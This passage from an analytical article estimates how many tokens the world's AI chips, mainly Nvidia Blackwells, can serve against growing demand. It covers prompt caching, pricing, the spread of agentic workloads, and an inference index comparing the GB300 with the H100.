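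However, most of the text an agent sends to a language model is repeated, because each step includes the earlier instructions, files and results. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark in which more than 95 percent of the prompt tokens were already in the cache. According to SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets*, the benchmark replays the patterns of real sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, including how much of each prompt repeats earlier text. Epoch AI's model treats every request as new, so it assumes the chips process the whole prompt each time.

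For long prompts, this could make Epoch AI's estimate several times too low. A 128,000-token conversation has a cache of about 4.5 gigabytes. Reading it 1,000 times, once for each token written, takes a rack 26 milliseconds at 30 percent of its rated bandwidth. If prefill took no time, the 48,000 racks could write up to about 1.8 billion tokens a second, nearly four times Epoch AI's 500 million. Speculative decoding could raise that limit up to threefold. When most of the prompt is in the cache, memory bandwidth becomes the main limit again, so the estimate depends much more on the 30 percent figure, which is poorly known.

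Prices also reflect the savings. On OpenRouter, an uncached input token costs nearly 8 times as much as a cached one, and an output token costs 28 times as much. At those ratios, an 86,200-token request with 95 percent of its input cached would cost about a fifth as much as it would without a cache.

Keeping all those caches takes a lot of memory. Nexithon Technologies describes a test by the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius, which ran 512 coding sessions at once on a server with eight B300s. When the caches had to fit in the chips' own memory, 60 percent of the prefill work repeated work the server had already done. Adding shared storage for the caches raised output 3.7 times. WEKA sells such storage, so it had a reason to choose a test in which storage helps.

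The estimate counts only the 3.4 million Blackwells, which provide about 40 percent of the world's computing capacity. It leaves out every TPU, Trainium and Hopper. Some of these chips are good at serving models. Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) report in *The Iron(wood) Throne* that Google's TPU v7 delivered up to 50 percent more performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 in a test with 8-bit numbers. If all the other chips served as many tokens per H100e as Blackwells do, the world total for short prompts would be 50 billion tokens a second. Hoppers serve far fewer, so the true total is probably lower.

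However, about a third of the Blackwells were sold in the last quarter of 2025 and may not have been running by the end of the year. Research and training also took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If two-thirds of the Blackwells were running and half of those served users, they could have generated about 7 billion tokens a second with short prompts.

The choice of model matters even more. In May 2026, Kimi K2.6 was the most capable open-weight model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, but it was well behind GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's price is twice its cost and that Moonshot, Kimi's developer, charges little more than cost. If so, GPT-5.5 would cost about 3.75 times as much to serve, and the same chips could generate about a quarter as many tokens with it.

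### Is demand outgrowing supply?

Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second across its services in spring 2026. The newsletter Exponential View estimated the total for all providers at 40 quadrillion a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. Both figures probably include prompts, so they are best compared with the right-hand column of the table above. Serving 5 billion tokens a second with Kimi K2.6 would take about 3 percent of Blackwell capacity for short or medium prompts and 8 percent for the longest ones.

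That suggests plenty of spare capacity, yet Anthropic was cutting users' quotas at peak hours and chip rental prices were rising. Much of this conflict may come from the assumptions above. If two-thirds of the Blackwells were running, half of those were serving users, and the model needed as much hardware to run as GPT-5.5, the same traffic would take about a third of the available capacity with short prompts and almost 90 percent with the longest prompts. Demand also varies over the day, and a company can't use another's idle chips unless it can rent them.

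Epoch AI also estimated potential demand from software engineers, who use AI more intensively than almost anyone else. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which works out to roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47 percent of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of the world's engineers each used between 1 million and 25 million output tokens a day, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion a second.

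Blackwells could meet even the top of that range with 25,000-token prompts, but not with 128,000-token ones. The comparison for longer prompts exaggerates the shortage, because Epoch AI calculated the 25 million tokens from the cost of shorter prompts. With 128,000-token prompts, $300 would buy only about 7 million output tokens, and the top of the range would fall to about 1.1 billion a second. That is still twice Epoch AI's capacity estimate, although caching could close the gap. The $300 is also a spending limit, and most engineers probably spend much less.

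The argument for a shortage therefore depends mostly on demand growing faster than supply. The number of tokens processed grew about 10× a year, both at Google and across all providers. Epoch AI found that token capacity would grow about 3.4× a year at any of the three prompt lengths, based on annual growth of 3.4× in computing capacity and 4.1× in memory bandwidth. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply would rise 2.9× a year. Demand would reach full capacity in a little over three years if it started at 3 percent of capacity, or in about one year if it started at a third.

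Both supply trends include the 2023 surge in chip sales, and computing capacity grew only 2.6× in the year to autumn 2026. Without better software or more efficient chip designs, supply is probably now growing by less than 3.4× a year.

But token counts are a poor measure of how much chip time users need. A cached prompt token takes far less work than a new one, and a token from a small model takes less than one from a large model. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know which models process the tokens or how prompt lengths have changed. Some of the growth also came from falling prices over the same period. Much of Google's traffic comes from summaries it adds to search results, so it is weak evidence of demand for the largest models.

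From early January to late November 2026, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52×, but spending on them grew only 8.4× because the average price per token fell 84 percent. Agents' share of tokens rose from 19 percent in December 2025 to 79 percent in November 2026, and customers switched to cheaper open-weight models. If prices roughly follow the cost of serving, demand for chip time grew closer to 8× than to 52×. Prices also depend on profit margins and hardware improvements, so spending is only a rough guide to that demand.

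Even 8× growth in less than a year is faster than supply grew. However, OpenRouter is a single platform and may have taken customers from others. It processed about 410 million tokens a second in the last full week of November, much less than Google did in the spring. Weekly spending has not kept pace with token use since early October, and OpenRouter suggests that customers may be managing costs more carefully.

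More efficient models affect both how many tokens the chips can serve and how many tokens users want. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year. Competition, better hardware and better algorithms all contribute. If a smaller model can do next year what a larger one does now, the same chips can serve several times as many users at the same quality. This reduces demand for large models, but cheaper tokens also make new uses worthwhile, and more capable large models attract new demand.

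Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of tokens from the largest models, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users wouldn't necessarily get worse answers, because small models are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon. Companies would keep using the largest models for work such as coding, where better results can justify a high price.

### The Inference Performance Index

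On 9 November 2026, Li introduced a unit designed for serving, the GB300 equivalent. Li's Inference Performance Index models how much of the same agentic work each type of chip could serve relative to a GB300. As with H100e, multiplying each type's score by the number sold and adding the results gives a world total.

The two units give very different results. On the agentic work that Li models, a GB300 has about 25 times the serving capacity of an H100, according to Nexithon Technologies, but only 2.5 times the 8-bit speed. The next table compares the chips on other measures. The 4-bit row uses the H100's 8-bit speed because the H100 has no faster 4-bit mode. The conversation row assumes Kimi K2.6 with 128,000-token prompts, running on eight linked H100s or 72 linked GB300s.

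| Measure | GB300 compared with H100 |
|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 2.4× |
| 8-bit operations per second | 2.5× |
| Memory capacity | 3.6× |
| 4-bit operations per second | 7.6× |
| Conversations held in memory per chip | 16× |
| Inference Performance Index | 25× |

The number of conversations that fit in memory rises much more than memory capacity because the weights take up a fixed amount of space. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, and Kimi K2.6's weights fill 500 of them. The remaining 140 gigabytes can hold about 31 conversations of 4.5 gigabytes each, or four per chip. A rack of 72 GB300s has 20,700 gigabytes, so it can hold the weights and about 4,500 conversations, or 62 per chip.

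Linking chips together saves memory bandwidth as well as space. In an eight-chip server, each chip stores an eighth of the weights and reads 62.5 gigabytes for every decoding step. That takes a B300 about 8 milliseconds, more than a quarter of the time available at 35 tokens a second. In a 72-chip rack, each chip reads only 7 gigabytes, which takes less than 1 millisecond and leaves the rest of the time for reading users' caches. According to Nexithon Technologies, the index gives a GB300 in a 72-chip rack about 1.9 times the capacity of a B300 in an eight-chip server, even though both use the same generation of silicon.

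Tests of real systems suggest that gains of this size are plausible. Wing VC reports that SemiAnalysis, running DeepSeek R1, measured 941 tokens a second per B200 in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a 72-chip rack, a factor of 4.4. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports another benchmark in which each GB300 handled 57.5 agents at once and each H200 handled 1.4, a factor of 41, even though the H200 is a better serving chip than the H100. These tests used particular models and speed requirements, so they support a large gap between the generations but don't confirm the 25× figure.

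Li combined the index with chip sales to get the 4.6× annual growth in agentic capacity published on 18 November. Over the same period, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6× a year. If both figures describe cumulative totals, the chips added during the year had 3.6 times the agentic capacity of all earlier chips and 1.6 times their 8-bit capacity. The new chips would therefore have about 2.25 times as much agentic capacity per H100e as the earlier chips had on average.

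That ratio is lower than the tenfold difference in serving capacity per H100e between a GB300 and an H100 because the earlier stock already included Blackwells, which dominate any total measured this way. If every Hopper had the same serving capacity as an H100, the 4.3 million Hoppers that Epoch AI counts would equal only about 170,000 GB300s. The true figure would be somewhat higher, because H200s have more memory and can therefore serve more.

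Old chips are less outdated for smaller models. A model that fits on one chip doesn't need 72 linked together, and short conversations don't need large caches. For such work, serving capacity probably grew by closer to 2.6×, as computing capacity did, than to 4.6×.

Some of the gain in agentic capacity also came from changes that companies can make only once, such as moving from eight-chip servers to 72-chip racks. Sustaining growth of 4.6× a year would require further gains from new designs. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that Rubin does more than ten times as much agentic work per watt as the previous generation. This is Nvidia's claim about its own product, but if most users see even half that gain, serving capacity will keep growing faster than H100e totals as Rubin replaces Blackwell.
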